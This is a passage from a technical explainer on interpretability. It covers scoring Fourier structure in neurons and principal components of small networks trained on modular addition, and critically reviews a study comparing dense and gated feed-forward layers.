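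A layer with three neurons and three equally strong frequencies is enough to see this. Let A, B and C be cosine waves in a + b at frequencies 14, 35 and 52, each scaled to a power of 1. In the first version of the layer, every neuron carries one wave. In the second, the neurons are

neuron 1 = (2A + 2B − C) / 3

neuron 2 = (2A − B + 2C) / 3

neuron 3 = (A − 2B − 2C) / 3

which is a rotation of the first version.

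| | power at 14 | power at 35 | power at 52 | Fourier concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate, neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| separate, neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| separate, neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| separate, summed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| rotated, neuron 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| rotated, neuron 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| rotated, neuron 3 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| rotated, summed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

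The average neuron's score falls from 1 to 0.44, while the summed spectrum keeps the same three peaks and has no power at the other 53 frequencies. The summed spectrum of a layer without preferred frequencies would be nearly flat. The summed rows score 0.33 because the power is split equally among three peaks, so the low score does not indicate disorder. In a summed spectrum, the number of peaks and the power between them are more informative than the highest peak's share.

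Three clear peaks don't guarantee that a rotation can separate the waves. Suppose all three neurons carry the same mixture, (A + B + C)/√3. The summed spectrum is again 1, 1, 1, but the layer varies along only one direction, and every axis with any activity has the mixture's score of 0.33. The peaks show that the layer uses few frequencies, but the analyst has to look for separate directions to find out whether the layer keeps the frequencies apart.

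### Why averages need weights

A plain average over neurons gives a nearly inactive neuron as much influence as the most active one. In Swaroop's networks the neurons fell into two clear groups, and setting the outputs of the less periodic group to zero changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average over 15 runs. Suppose 300 of 512 neurons score 0.95, and the other 212 score 0.08 and have a hundredth of the power each. The plain average is 0.59, which makes the layer look half organised. The power-weighted average is 0.94.

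The weights should be the variances of the profiles, because C describes the profiles and not the raw activations. The weighted average then equals the sum of each neuron's power at its strongest frequency, divided by the layer's total power. A rotation can't change that total, so if the average rises after a rotation, the new axes separate the frequencies better. The average can't fall below the largest share that any one frequency has in the summed spectrum, which is 0.33 in the example with three frequencies.

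Weighting matters most when comparing neurons with principal components. Smithline and Mascioli compare the plain average over all neurons with the average over the six components with the largest variance. Only the neuron average includes low-variance signals, so part of any gap between the two can arise even if the structure is not rotated relative to the neurons. Comparing weighted averages over all neurons and all components would remove this advantage for the components.

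Variance is not the same as importance, of course. A very active neuron with small outgoing weights contributes little to the answer.

### Other measures compared

Researchers have used several other numbers to describe the same kind of structure. The table below shows what each gives for a layer whose structure is known. It assumes 512 neurons, a modulus of 113 and profiles that contain five equally strong frequencies, each in its own plane, with all the planes perpendicular to each other. In the first column, the neurons form five equal groups and each neuron follows one frequency. The second column applies a random rotation to this layer, and the third replaces the profiles with white noise. The values follow from the definitions and are approximate for the random cases.

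| measure | one frequency per neuron | same layer, rotated | white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier concentration, weighted average | 1 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| periodicity score, average | 56 | 19 | 2.4 |
| share of the top five frequencies in the summed spectrum | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| variance explained by the top ten components | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| participation ratio | 10 | 10 | 92 |
| synchronisation | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

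Only the first two measures change much when the layer rotates, so the others can show that a layer has structure but not whether that structure lines up with neurons.

**Explained variance** is the share of the activations' variance that the top k principal components account for. It measures how few directions the layer uses but not what those directions represent. Ten directions that carried waves that depend only on a, or arbitrary functions of the input, would score as high as the ten directions of a network that adds correctly. It also depends on k.

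**The participation ratio** removes that choice. If the variances along the principal components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

With k equal variances and no others, this gives exactly k, so one can read it as an effective number of directions. Sivasankar uses a version based on singular values, which are the square roots of the λs up to scale. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) computes an effective rank from the entropy of a weight matrix's singular values. That also gives k for k equal values, but otherwise the definitions disagree. For variances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the participation ratio is 1.9. Using the corresponding singular values, the participation ratio is 3.2 and the entropy formula gives 3.6. Comparing effective numbers of directions across papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper uses.

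Like explained variance, these counts contain no information about frequency. They are also only loosely related to what the network has learned. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank of the feed-forward layer's input weights fell by about 60% in networks that learned to add, and by 15–23% in networks that only memorised their training pairs. In a simpler network with squared activations, it fell by only about 10%, although that network also learned the task.

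The same paper shows how much a count of directions depends on the criterion. After one of these simpler networks had learned to add, keeping 65 of the 128 directions in its first layer preserved 99% of its test accuracy, but keeping its outputs within 10% of their original values took about 122. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so when that output leads by a wide margin, the network can lose many directions that affect its outputs and still give the same answer.

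**The top-five share** is the fraction of total power at the five strongest frequencies, so it accounts for circuits that use several. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, applied it to the embeddings of networks that add modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the power in a transformer, 74.7% in a network without attention that used the smooth nonlinearity GELU, and 75.6% in one that used ReLU. They suggest that attention promotes a sparser solution. The evidence is weak because they analysed one training run per architecture, and the transformer also had a different optimizer and much stronger weight decay. The transformer's top five also include frequency 0, the constant, which is not in the top five of the other networks.

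This share comes from a summed spectrum, so rotation doesn't change it and it can't show whether single coordinates are orderly. It is also lower for networks that use many frequencies. In Swaroop's networks, the neurons' frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48. If all 48 were equally strong, the top five would hold about 10% of the power, even if every neuron followed a single frequency perfectly. The feed-forward layer works from the embeddings, so their spectrum doesn't show whether the layer then forms waves in a + b.

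Swaroop devised the **periodicity score**, which divides the magnitude of the largest Fourier coefficient by the average magnitude over all frequencies except the constant. Magnitude here is the square root of power. Swaroop applied the score to each neuron's input weights for *a*. Random weights score about 2 to 3, while most trained neurons scored above 7.5 and the rest scored below 5. Moving the threshold anywhere between 6 and 9 hardly changed the grouping, so the score sorts those neurons reliably.

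The score is less convenient as a graded scale. Its maximum depends on the modulus (48 for 97 and 56 for 113), and because it uses magnitudes, weak harmonics count for more than they do in a measure based on power. A perfect square wave modulo 97 scores about 16, a third of the maximum, but has a Fourier concentration of 0.81. The score also describes input weights, so it can't establish that the neuron's output contains a wave in a + b.

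**Synchronisation** measures how far neurons agree on a frequency. Sivasankar takes the strongest frequency in each neuron's profile, finds the share of neurons with the most common one, and rescales that share so that 0 means the neurons are divided equally among all frequencies and 1 means they all agree. For the task in the table, a share m gives a score of (m − 1/56) / (1 − 1/56). A layer of perfect neurons divided equally among five frequencies scores only 0.19. The rotated layer scores about the same, because a neuron counts fully towards its strongest frequency even if that frequency is only slightly stronger than the next. The measure is suited to detecting a layer that has converged on one frequency, but the known addition circuits do not work that way.

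The duplicated frequencies cause trouble here too. The powers at k and p − k are equal in theory, but rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁴ decide which one a computer ranks first, so neurons with the same frequency end up in two different groups. Before Sivasankar merged the pairs, a layer in perfect agreement scored as low as 0.52 on one task. The revised paper also withdraws an earlier version's significance test, which turned out to be degenerate.

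Every measure in this section except explained variance and the participation ratio depends on the order in which the transform takes the answers, and Sivasankar's main experiment varies that order. For addition, the order 0, 1, 2 and so on is correct because adding a fixed number shifts the list. For multiplication modulo a prime, the correct order is 1, g, g² and so on, where g is a number whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders, so that multiplying by a fixed number becomes a shift. Sivasankar read the same profiles from 60 networks trained on multiplication in this order, in the natural order and in random orders. In all 60 networks, synchronisation reached a fixed threshold of 0.50 in the correct order before it did in the others.

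The fixed threshold favoured the correct order, because untrained networks already score higher in it. With thresholds set at equal distances above the untrained levels, that order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each of the three primes. A poor choice of transform can therefore produce a flat spectrum even when the neurons are perfectly orderly. On modular addition an analyst can rule this out, because the task determines the order.

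## Rotating the activations with principal component analysis

If a layer's summed spectrum has a few clear peaks but its neurons score poorly, the analyst can use principal component analysis to look for better axes. This method ranks perpendicular directions by how much the activations vary along them. It uses no information about frequencies, so it isn't tuned to find waves, but sufficiently symmetrical data can produce wave-shaped components even without a circuit.

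### The procedure

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the hidden vector at the equals sign, where the network gives its answer. Stack the vectors into a matrix with one row per pair and one column per neuron.
2. Subtract each column's mean. Call the result X.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition X = U S Vᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂ and so on of V are the principal components, which are perpendicular directions of length 1. The variance along the i-th component is sᵢ²/12,769, where sᵢ is the i-th singular value.
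4. Project the activations onto the first k components. Each product X vᵢ is a list of 12,769 numbers, just like the activations of a single neuron.
5. Compute the Fourier concentration of each list as if it came from a neuron.

Smithline and Mascioli follow these steps with k = 10. One can also find the same components by computing the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XᵀX/12,769, which are the directions that the matrix only stretches. Their eigenvalues, the stretching factors, are the variances.

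### Where to record

In a dense layer, the analyst can record activations before or after the nonlinearity. The 512 values before the nonlinearity are weighted sums of the 128 entries of x, so they vary along at most 128 directions. PCA on these values describes what the layer takes from its input, not what it computes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that most first-layer neurons receive a wave in a plus a wave in b. That signal averages to zero over pairs with the same sum, so the Fourier concentration of those averages is meaningless.

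Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded activations before the ReLU to compare what different kinds of attention pass on, and they did not average over sums. An analyst looking for waves in a + b should record the hidden vector after the nonlinearity, just before W_down multiplies it.

In a gated layer, the corresponding point to record activations is after the multiplication. Recording the two factors as well helps locate where single neurons lose their order. The factors were more orderly than the product in one gated network, where Smithline and Mascioli measured an average concentration per neuron of 0.36 in the gate, 0.37 in the other factor and 0.22 in the product, on the scale that appears to end at 0.5.

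### Averaging before or after PCA

Even after the nonlinearity, the components with the most variance need not depend on a + b. The idealised ReLU neuron of Yip and colleagues, which receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), is a good example. For a group of such neurons with the same frequency and evenly spread phases, PCA gives the following components:

| component | what varies along it | share of the group's variance |
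|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a wave in a plus a wave in b | 37% each |
| 3 | a function of a − b | 11% |
| 4 and 5 | waves in a + b, multiplied by \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| | 7% each |

The first three components have flat profiles, so their scores are meaningless too. In a layer with five equally strong frequencies of this kind, waves in a + b would first appear in the sixteenth component, so an analyst who examined only the first ten would miss the circuit.

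The remedy is to average the hidden vectors of all pairs with the same sum, then run PCA on the 113 averages, one for each sum. In the idealised group, the first two components are then pure waves in a + b and together hold about 95% of the remaining variance. The analyst must already know that a + b is the quantity of interest, so on an unfamiliar task, PCA on the raw activations is the natural starting point.

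Smithline and Mascioli run PCA on the raw activations and average afterwards. Attention in their networks is trained and can form products before the feed-forward layer, so the figures in the table may not apply to those networks. But Smithline and Mascioli do not report how much of each component's variance remains after averaging.

### Preparing the data

PCA works best on the full set of inputs because waves in a + b at different frequencies are then exactly uncorrelated. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) used PCA as a baseline for its own method and fitted it to the 30% of pairs used to train the networks. In a random sample of that size, two such waves typically have a correlation of about 0.01, which matters only if their variances are nearly equal.

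Subtracting the mean matters for PCA as well as for scoring. In the idealised neuron, the mean accounts for a third of the average squared activation. Without this step, the first component of a layer with five frequencies would point almost exactly along the vector of means. All the other components would then have to be perpendicular to the first, even if the features are not.

Dividing each column by its standard deviation, a common option in PCA, is usually a mistake here, although it prevents a few very active neurons from dominating. It stretches the space instead of rotating it, so perpendicular features may no longer be perpendicular, and nearly inactive neurons count as much as the rest. It can also remove the differences in variance that PCA relies on. Suppose neuron 1 carries one wave with variance 2.0 and neuron 2 carries another with variance 0.5. PCA returns these two neurons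 as its components. After the division, both variances are 1, and PCA can return any mixture of the two.

There is, however, an argument for some kind of scaling. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights quadruples the neuron's variance without changing the function the network computes. Weight decay removes much of this freedom by favouring a particular balance between incoming and outgoing weights. To remove the rest, the analyst can multiply each neuron's activations by the length of its outgoing weight vector, so that the variance reflects how much the neuron contributes to the output. Running PCA both with and without this scaling is a useful way to check how much the components depend on a choice that the data do not determine.

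Bushnaq and colleagues rescale later, after rotating to the principal components. They drop the components with almost no variance and scale the rest to a variance of 1. This doesn't change any component's Fourier concentration, because the score is a ratio, but it means variance can no longer be used to choose between rotations. They do this to prepare for a second rotation, which follows a different criterion.

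The number of components k should be at least twice the number of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports three to seven frequencies in earlier networks with trained embeddings, which would require 6 to 14 components. Ten components are enough for five frequencies, provided that the waves in a + b are the first components.

Scoring all 512 components takes hardly any longer than scoring only the first k, so the choice of k matters mainly when summarizing the scores. A plain average can mislead because it weights every component equally. In the gated layers of Smithline and Mascioli, the first three components hold 96.5% of the variance, so the other three get half the weight in the six-component average but hold at most 3.5% of the variance. Listing each component's variance, score and strongest frequency avoids this problem.

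### When the components are the features

Suppose that the hidden vector, after subtraction of the mean, is

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where the features f₁, f₂ and so on vary with the input and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on are fixed and have length 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is

C = λ₁d₁d₁ᵀ + λ₂d₂d₂ᵀ + …

where λᵢ is the variance of fᵢ. If the directions are also perpendicular, multiplying C by d₁ gives λ₁d₁, because every other term contains a product such as d₂ᵀd₁, which is zero. So d₁ is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ₁, and the same holds for the other directions. If the variances all differ, C has no other eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues (apart from changes of sign and length), so PCA has to return exactly these directions.

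PCA therefore recovers the features if they are uncorrelated, lie along perpendicular directions and differ in variance. Modular addition largely satisfies the first condition, because waves at different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of pairs. The exception is a feature with harmonics, such as a square wave at frequency 14, which is correlated with a separate feature at frequency 42.

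The directions are exactly perpendicular if every neuron follows a single frequency, because the groups then share no neurons. In other layers they may not be exactly perpendicular, although a few directions in 512 dimensions tend to be nearly so by chance.

The condition that the variances differ is the least certain to hold. In Nanda and colleagues' network, frequencies 14, 35 and 41 contribute about equally to the logits. If they are also about equally strong in the hidden vector, PCA will have trouble separating them.

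### Three cases with two neurons

Let A and B be cosine waves in a + b at two different frequencies, each with an amplitude of 1 and therefore a variance of 0.5. Suppose first that a layer carries 2A and B along perpendicular directions, rotated by 45 degrees from the neuron axes:

neuron 1 = (2A − B) / √2

neuron 2 = (2A + B) / √2

Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so each neuron has 80% of its power at A's frequency and 20% at B's. Someone inspecting the neurons would find the same frequency twice and might dismiss the other as noise. The covariance matrix is

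| | neuron 1 | neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| neuron 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Its eigenvalues are 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.0 and 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5, which are the variances of 2A and B. The first component is (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 = 2A and the second is (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2 = B, so PCA has undone the rotation completely.

If both amplitudes are 1, the neurons become (A − B)/√2 and (A + B)/√2, and each has half its power at each frequency. Both have a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is zero, so every direction in the plane has the same variance. PCA may therefore return A and B, the original neurons, or any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane. A randomly chosen rotation would score 82% on average, so a fairly high score could be luck.

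For the third case, keep the amplitudes equal but put the directions 60 degrees apart:

neuron 1 = A + 0.5B

neuron 2 = 0.866B

The neurons are quite informative, with 80% and 100% of their power at a single frequency. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. Its first eigenvector lies halfway between the two directions, because that is where the waves reinforce each other most, and the second is perpendicular to it. The components are 0.866(A + B) and 0.5(B − A), so here PCA has turned two readable neurons into mixtures that each have exactly half their power at each frequency.

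Different amplitudes would have limited the damage, as the last row of this table shows:

| amplitudes of A and B | angle between directions | variances of the components | neuron scores | component scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 90° | 2.0 and 0.5 | 80%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| 1 and 1 | 90° | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50%, 50% | arbitrary, 50% to 100% |
| 1 and 1 | 60° | 0.75 and 0.25 | 80%, 100% | 50%, 50% |
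| 2 and 1 | 60° | 2.15 and 0.35 | 94%, 100% | 92%, 92% |

When A and B have equal amplitudes, even a tiny overlap between their directions makes each principal component an equal mixture of the two. This happens, for example, when the directions are 89 degrees apart and the variances are 0.509 and 0.491. Exact right angles are unlikely in a trained network, so when two frequencies are equally strong, PCA is more likely to return a bad rotation than a random one.

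### The cosine and sine of one frequency

One tie is almost unavoidable, because each frequency needs both a cosine and a sine. Write s for a + b, and suppose that neuron i carries the wave rᵢ cos(ws + φᵢ). This equals

rᵢ cos φᵢ · cos(ws) − rᵢ sin φᵢ · sin(ws)

so the layer stores cos(ws) along the direction with entries rᵢ cos φᵢ, and sin(ws) along the direction with entries −rᵢ sin φᵢ. If the neurons are equally strong and their phases evenly spread, these two directions are perpendicular and equally long. The two waves also have equal variance, so the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane. Yip and colleagues' account of the dense layer requires evenly spread phases, so one should expect a close tie there. With random phases it would be looser. For 44 neurons of equal strength, the larger variance would typically be about 1.3 times the smaller one.

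PCA then returns cos(ws + θ) and sin(ws + θ) with an arbitrary phase θ. The arbitrary phase doesn't lower the score, because any weighted sum of cos(ws) and sin(ws) is a pure wave at the same frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect up to two pure features per frequency, differing in phase. An analyst should look for pairs of components with the same frequency and similar variances, and shouldn't attach meaning to the sums at which one of them peaks.

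A larger tie within one frequency needs more care. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' network with four equal components per frequency, PCA can combine the waves in a and the waves in b in any proportion. The frequency is still correct, but a plot of one component might suggest that the layer has already combined a with b, when only PCA has.

### Ties between frequencies

Ties between different frequencies do lower the score. If two frequencies are equally strong, their planes form a four-dimensional space with the same variance in every direction. On average, a random axis in that space has 75% of its power at its strongest frequency.

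Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran PCA separately on each frequency's neurons. This avoids the problem only if each neuron has a dominant frequency, which neurons in a gated layer may not have.

Smithline and Mascioli report an average score of 0.36 for the six leading components of their dense layers, or 0.72 of the maximum if that maximum is 0.5. They attribute these modest scores to PCA averaging across neurons with different frequencies. That explanation is incomplete, because PCA keeps uncorrelated groups of neurons apart as long as their variances differ. Equal variances would explain the mixing, and 0.72 is close to the 0.75 expected when two frequencies have equal variance. But the average also includes a run with unusually disordered neurons, so it isn't enough to show that equal variances caused the mixing.

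Results can also vary a good deal between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues applied PCA to five transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They recorded activations after the embedding, after attention and just before the output step, but not in the hidden vector of the feed-forward layer, and examined ten components at each point. In the five models, 16, 13, 18, 16 and 5 of the 30 components had more than 90% of their variance in a single wave.

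In the network where PCA found only 5 pure directions, their own method, which also uses gradients, found 13, so PCA had missed some. The difference arose mainly after the embedding, where they expected each feature to have a single frequency. A tie would also explain this result, but they did not test for one.

### Detecting ties and comparing subspaces

The first thing to check is the sorted list of variances. Two similar values are expected for each frequency, while three or more in a row are a warning that planes may have been mixed. The effect of a near-tie can be estimated. If two features have variances that differ by Δ, and a small disturbance adds a covariance ε between them, the components turn away from the features by an angle θ given by

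tan 2θ = 2ε / Δ

With ε = 0.01 and variances of 2.0 and 0.5, the angle is 0.4 degrees. With variances of 0.51 and 0.49, it is 22.5 degrees, and each component's score falls to about 85%.

Another check is to split the pairs (a, b) randomly into two halves and run PCA on each. The dot product of corresponding components v and v′ should have an absolute value close to 1. A low value suggests a tie, where small differences between the halves are enough to rotate the axes. This check detects only very close ties. For waves of amplitude 1, differences between the halves change the covariance by only about 0.004, so components whose variances differ by more than a few per cent will look stable.

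When components change between the halves, the analyst should compare the subspaces they span. If the columns of a matrix V are the first k components from one half, and the columns of V′ are the first k from the other, then the singular values of VᵀV′ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If these values are all close to 1, the subspaces are nearly the same, even if the individual components differ.

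Suppose one half gives the cosine and sine of a frequency and the other gives the same pair rotated by 40 degrees. The dot products of corresponding components are only 0.77, but both singular values are 1. By comparison, two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of about 0.02.

The subspace should end at a clear drop in variance. If the cut falls between two tied components, one half may include a direction that the other leaves out, and the subspaces will seem to differ. Once the subspaces from the two halves match, the analyst can add up the spectra of the tied components, since rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change the sum. If the summed spectrum of four tied components has two peaks of equal power, for example, PCA has probably mixed two planes. The analyst can then conclude that the subspace carries two frequencies,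 but should not make claims about its individual axes.

Components can be stable without being features. In the example with directions 60 degrees apart, the variances of 0.75 and 0.25 are far from equal, and PCA would find the same even mixtures in both halves of the data. Components that are stable and well separated in variance but still mixed suggest that the features overlap.

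## The experiment on gated feed-forward layers

Smithline and Mascioli used this procedure to compare four kinds of feed-forward layer in small transformers. Their main finding is that a mixture-of-experts layer leads the network to do more of its computation in attention, especially in addition with carrying. They also found that the neurons of a gated layer show much less Fourier structure than those of a dense layer, while its principal components show at least as much. They call this a "secondary finding" in their abstract and explain it as a rotation, in which gating moves the structure out of the neuron basis and leaves the computation intact. The measurements fit that explanation and two others.

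### Four layers with the same number of parameters

Each network is a transformer with one attention layer of four heads and one feed-forward layer. Smithline and Mascioli trained each one to add modulo 113 on 30% of the input pairs, with strong weight decay and 40,000 passes through the data. They left out the normalisation step that language models usually apply to each token's vector.

The networks differ only in their feed-forward layer. The mixture of experts (MoE) sends each token to one of four small dense networks, and the MoE-GLU sends each token to one of four small gated networks. The widths give all four layers the same number of parameters to within 2%. σ is the smooth function GELU in all the main results on modular addition. Only the dense layer and the MoE have bias terms.

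| | dense | GLU | MoE | MoE-GLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | 512 | 340 | 4 × 128 | 4 × 85 |
| parameters in the layer | 131,712 | 130,560 | 132,608 | 131,072 |
| Fourier concentration, mean over neurons | 0.34 ± 0.13 | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| Fourier concentration, first component | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Fourier concentration, mean of first six components | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
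| variance explained by first ten components | 85.8% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 98.2% |

Values are averages over five training runs, and figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. Scores in this section are on the published scale, which appears to end at 0.5.

The first six components score about the same as the neurons in the dense layer and the MoE, but almost three times as high in the two gated layers. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that the Fourier circuit is still there, in a low-dimensional subspace that is "simply rotated relative to the neuron basis".

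With only five runs per layer, the difference between dense and gated neurons is less certain than it looks from the averages. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the dense layer against the GLU, and about 0.002 for the MoE against the MoE-GLU. The dense result is weak mainly because the neurons in one run average 0.09, while those in the other four average about 0.40. Gating probably lowers the neuron scores, and the mixtures of experts provide the better evidence for this.

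How much gating hides the structure also varies a good deal from run to run. No score can be much below 0.01, so a mean of 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.12 requires at least one GLU run to average about 0.24 or more. In that network, a typical neuron had roughly half of its averaged activity at one frequency.

### Where the neurons lose their order

In the GLU network that Smithline and Mascioli analyzed, the average neuron score falls from 0.360 in the gate and 0.371 in the up-projection (W_up x) to 0.220 in their product. Neurons in a dense layer average 0.443. About two-thirds of the gap between the dense layer and the product therefore arises at the multiplication, and the rest is already present in the gate and up-projection. This is a single network, but the drop is large, and it occurs at the multiplication, which a dense layer doesn't have.

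They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a vector through weighted sums, on the gate, the up-projection and the product. Every probe reached 100% accuracy, which they take as a sign that the gate preserves the task information. But the up-projection is a linear map of the layer's input x, so any information a linear probe can read from it could also be read linearly from x. The probes are therefore no evidence that the gated layer performs the Fourier computation.

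The GLU has only 340 neurons and the dense layer has 512, so another control tests whether the number of neurons matters. It uses the add-7 task, in which the network adds 7 to a three-digit number digit by digit. Halving the dense layer from 256 neurons to 128 barely changed the average score (0.44 and 0.45), while a GLU with 128 neurons scored 0.07. That GLU had as many neurons as the narrow dense layer and more parameters, so a shortage of either does not explain its low score.

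However, an average of 0.07 is impossible under the paper's definition. For add-7, Smithline and Mascioli group the inputs by their remainder modulo 10. A list of ten numbers has nine Fourier coefficients besides the constant, so the strongest of them must hold at least one ninth of the power, or 0.11. Perhaps the calculation kept the constant in the total, counted silent neurons as zero or grouped the inputs differently. Any of these could affect gated and dense layers unequally, which makes the control less convincing. The values for dense layers do show that width makes little difference there.

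The choice of σ matters little. When Smithline and Mascioli replaced GELU with SiLU, the function that SwiGLU uses, the GLU neurons again averaged 0.17, and the first component scored 0.48 instead of 0.49. One of the five SiLU networks failed to learn the task and ended at 31.5% accuracy, so this repeat is noisier than the original.

Another experiment by Smithline and Mascioli suggests why gated neurons might specialise less. They froze the feed-forward layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest of the network around it. Accuracy on modular addition averaged 3.9% with a frozen dense layer and 58.5% with a frozen GLU. The standard deviation for the GLU was 46.4 percentage points, so some networks learned the task well and others hardly at all. The neurons of a random layer are not aligned with any feature, yet attention and the embeddings can sometimes use the products that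 a random GLU computes. This result is consistent with the earlier argument that gating weakens the pressure on neurons to align with features, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns accuracy rather than neuron scores.

### Rotation or new frequencies

A rotation redistributes waves among neurons but can't create a frequency or remove one. Multiplication can do both. Write s for a + b and C(k) for the wave cos(2πks/113). Then

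C(14) · C(35) = ½ C(21) + ½ C(49)

Nothing is left at 14 or 35, and no rotation of the hidden vector could bring those two back.

The usual scores can't distinguish this from a rotation. Compare two small layers with two neurons each, where S(k) is the sine wave that corresponds to C(k):

| | rotated layer | multiplying layer |
|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | ½ C(14) + ½ C(35) | C(14) · C(35) = ½ C(21) + ½ C(49) |
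| neuron 2 | ½ C(14) − ½ C(35) | S(14) · S(35) = ½ C(21) − ½ C(49) |
| share of each neuron's power at its strongest frequency | one half | one half |
| sum of the two neurons | C(14) | C(21) |
| difference of the two neurons | C(35) | C(49) |
| peaks in the summed spectrum | 14 and 35 | 21 and 49 |

In both layers the neurons are even mixtures, and their sum and difference are pure waves, which PCA would find if the waves' variances differed a little. So either layer could produce the pattern that Smithline and Mascioli report, with low scores for neurons and high scores for components. The two layers differ in which frequencies their components carry.

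Multiplication doesn't always introduce new frequencies into the averages over pairs with the same sum. It does so only if both factors already contain waves in a + b, because the product of a wave in a and a wave in b either keeps their common frequency or averages to zero. Attention can supply these, and the up-projection's score of 0.371 suggests that it does, because a linear map of x can contain such waves only if x does. (The score would mean little if averaging removed nearly all of the up-projection's activity.)

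A rough calculation shows that multiplication alone, without a rotation, could account for the drop in that network. It assumes that each factor depends only on a + b and has about 72% of its power at one frequency, which corresponds to the published 0.36, with the rest spread widely over other frequencies. The product would then score about 0.18 if the factors share their main frequency and 0.13 if they don't. The measured value is 0.22. The gate probably raises it above these estimates, because the output of GELU has a positive mean, and multiplying by a constant leaves the other factor's frequencies unchanged. The assumptions are too simple to establish that multiplication is the actual cause.

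Smithline and Mascioli do not report the summed spectrum of the hidden vector, which would largely decide the question when compared with the frequencies in the logits. Everything after the multiplication is linear, so the later matrices can strengthen or suppress a wave but can't change its frequency. If gating only rotates the circuit, the hidden vector should have peaks only at the few frequencies that the logits use. Extra peaks would be by-products of the multiplication.

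Neurons can contain many such unwanted frequencies without impairing the network's answers, because the output weights can cancel them. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes this for a network with squared activations that adds modulo p. Most of the terms from squaring have random phases and cancel in the output, while the waves in a + b minus the candidate answer have synchronised phases and add up.

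The explained variance is good evidence against large-scale mixing. Ten components account for 100.0% of the variance in the GLU, and each frequency takes up two directions, so the components can represent at most five frequencies. If both factors contained waves in a + b at the same four frequencies, their products could contain sixteen frequencies, which would need 32 directions. Mixing between two frequencies would produce only four, which would fit because they need eight directions. The result is therefore consistent with both the rotation account and a modest amount of mixing.

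### Why the neurons should score higher

The GLU's low dimension creates a different problem for the rotation account. The layer's first three components hold 96.5% of the variance. Suppose the first two are the cosine and sine of one frequency, as one would expect from the known circuit. They are the largest two of the three, so they hold at least 64% of the variance. Smithline and Mascioli report a score above 0.43 for each, so at least 86% of each component's averaged power is at its strongest frequency. That frequency then holds at least 55% of the whole layer's power, provided that averaging over pairs with the same sum shrinks all components about equally.

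The power-weighted average over neurons can't fall below that share, which is 0.28 on the published scale, but the reported average is 0.17. A rotation can't explain the discrepancy, since the limit applies to any set of perpendicular axes. (The limit is approximate, because the published values are themselves averages over runs.)

The reported average is unweighted, however, so many nearly silent neurons could pull it below the limit. Smithline and Mascioli also report that the GLU's weights shrank to 0.21 times their former size while the network grokked, which would fit a layer that had switched off many neurons. In that case, the active neurons might be perfectly readable once the silent ones are excluded, and the experiment would mainly show an effect of averaging.

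The assumption about averaging over pairs could also be wrong. If the components with the most variance depend mainly on a, b or a − b, as they do in the idealised ReLU layer, we can learn little about the addition circuit from the 96.5%.

Alternatively, the first three components could belong to three different frequencies. The limit would then fall to about 0.14, which the neurons satisfy. But each cosine or sine would lack a partner of similar strength, so this seems the least likely of the three possibilities.

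Each component's strongest frequency, the variance it keeps after averaging and a power-weighted neuron average would be enough to decide between them.

### Networks that had not learned the task

Smithline and Mascioli state that all four kinds of network reach about 100% test accuracy. Their more detailed results contradict this for the dense layer. Only three of the five dense networks grokked within the 40,000 passes, and only 12 of 20 did in a larger set. In one of their tables, the dense networks have a mean accuracy of 66.8%. If the three successful networks were close to 100%, the other two averaged about 17%.

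The dense baseline therefore seems to include networks that had not finished learning. They may not explain the run with a neuron score of 0.09, since two networks failed and only one run has such a low score. A network can have orderly neurons before it generalises. Swaroop extracted the phases from trained networks that got only 0.40% of sums right and used them to build idealised networks that got 95.8% right. The same method recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had fitted their training pairs but had not yet grokked.

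Leaving out the unfinished networks would probably raise the dense average and widen its gap to the gated layers. Even at 0.40, the neurons would be less orderly than those of He and colleagues, who found a single frequency in every neuron of a two-layer ReLU network. Including the unfinished networks affects the comparison of explained variance more. A network that still relies on memorised pairs is likely to use more directions, so part of the difference between 85.8% for the dense layer and 100.0% for the GLU may reflect incomplete training.

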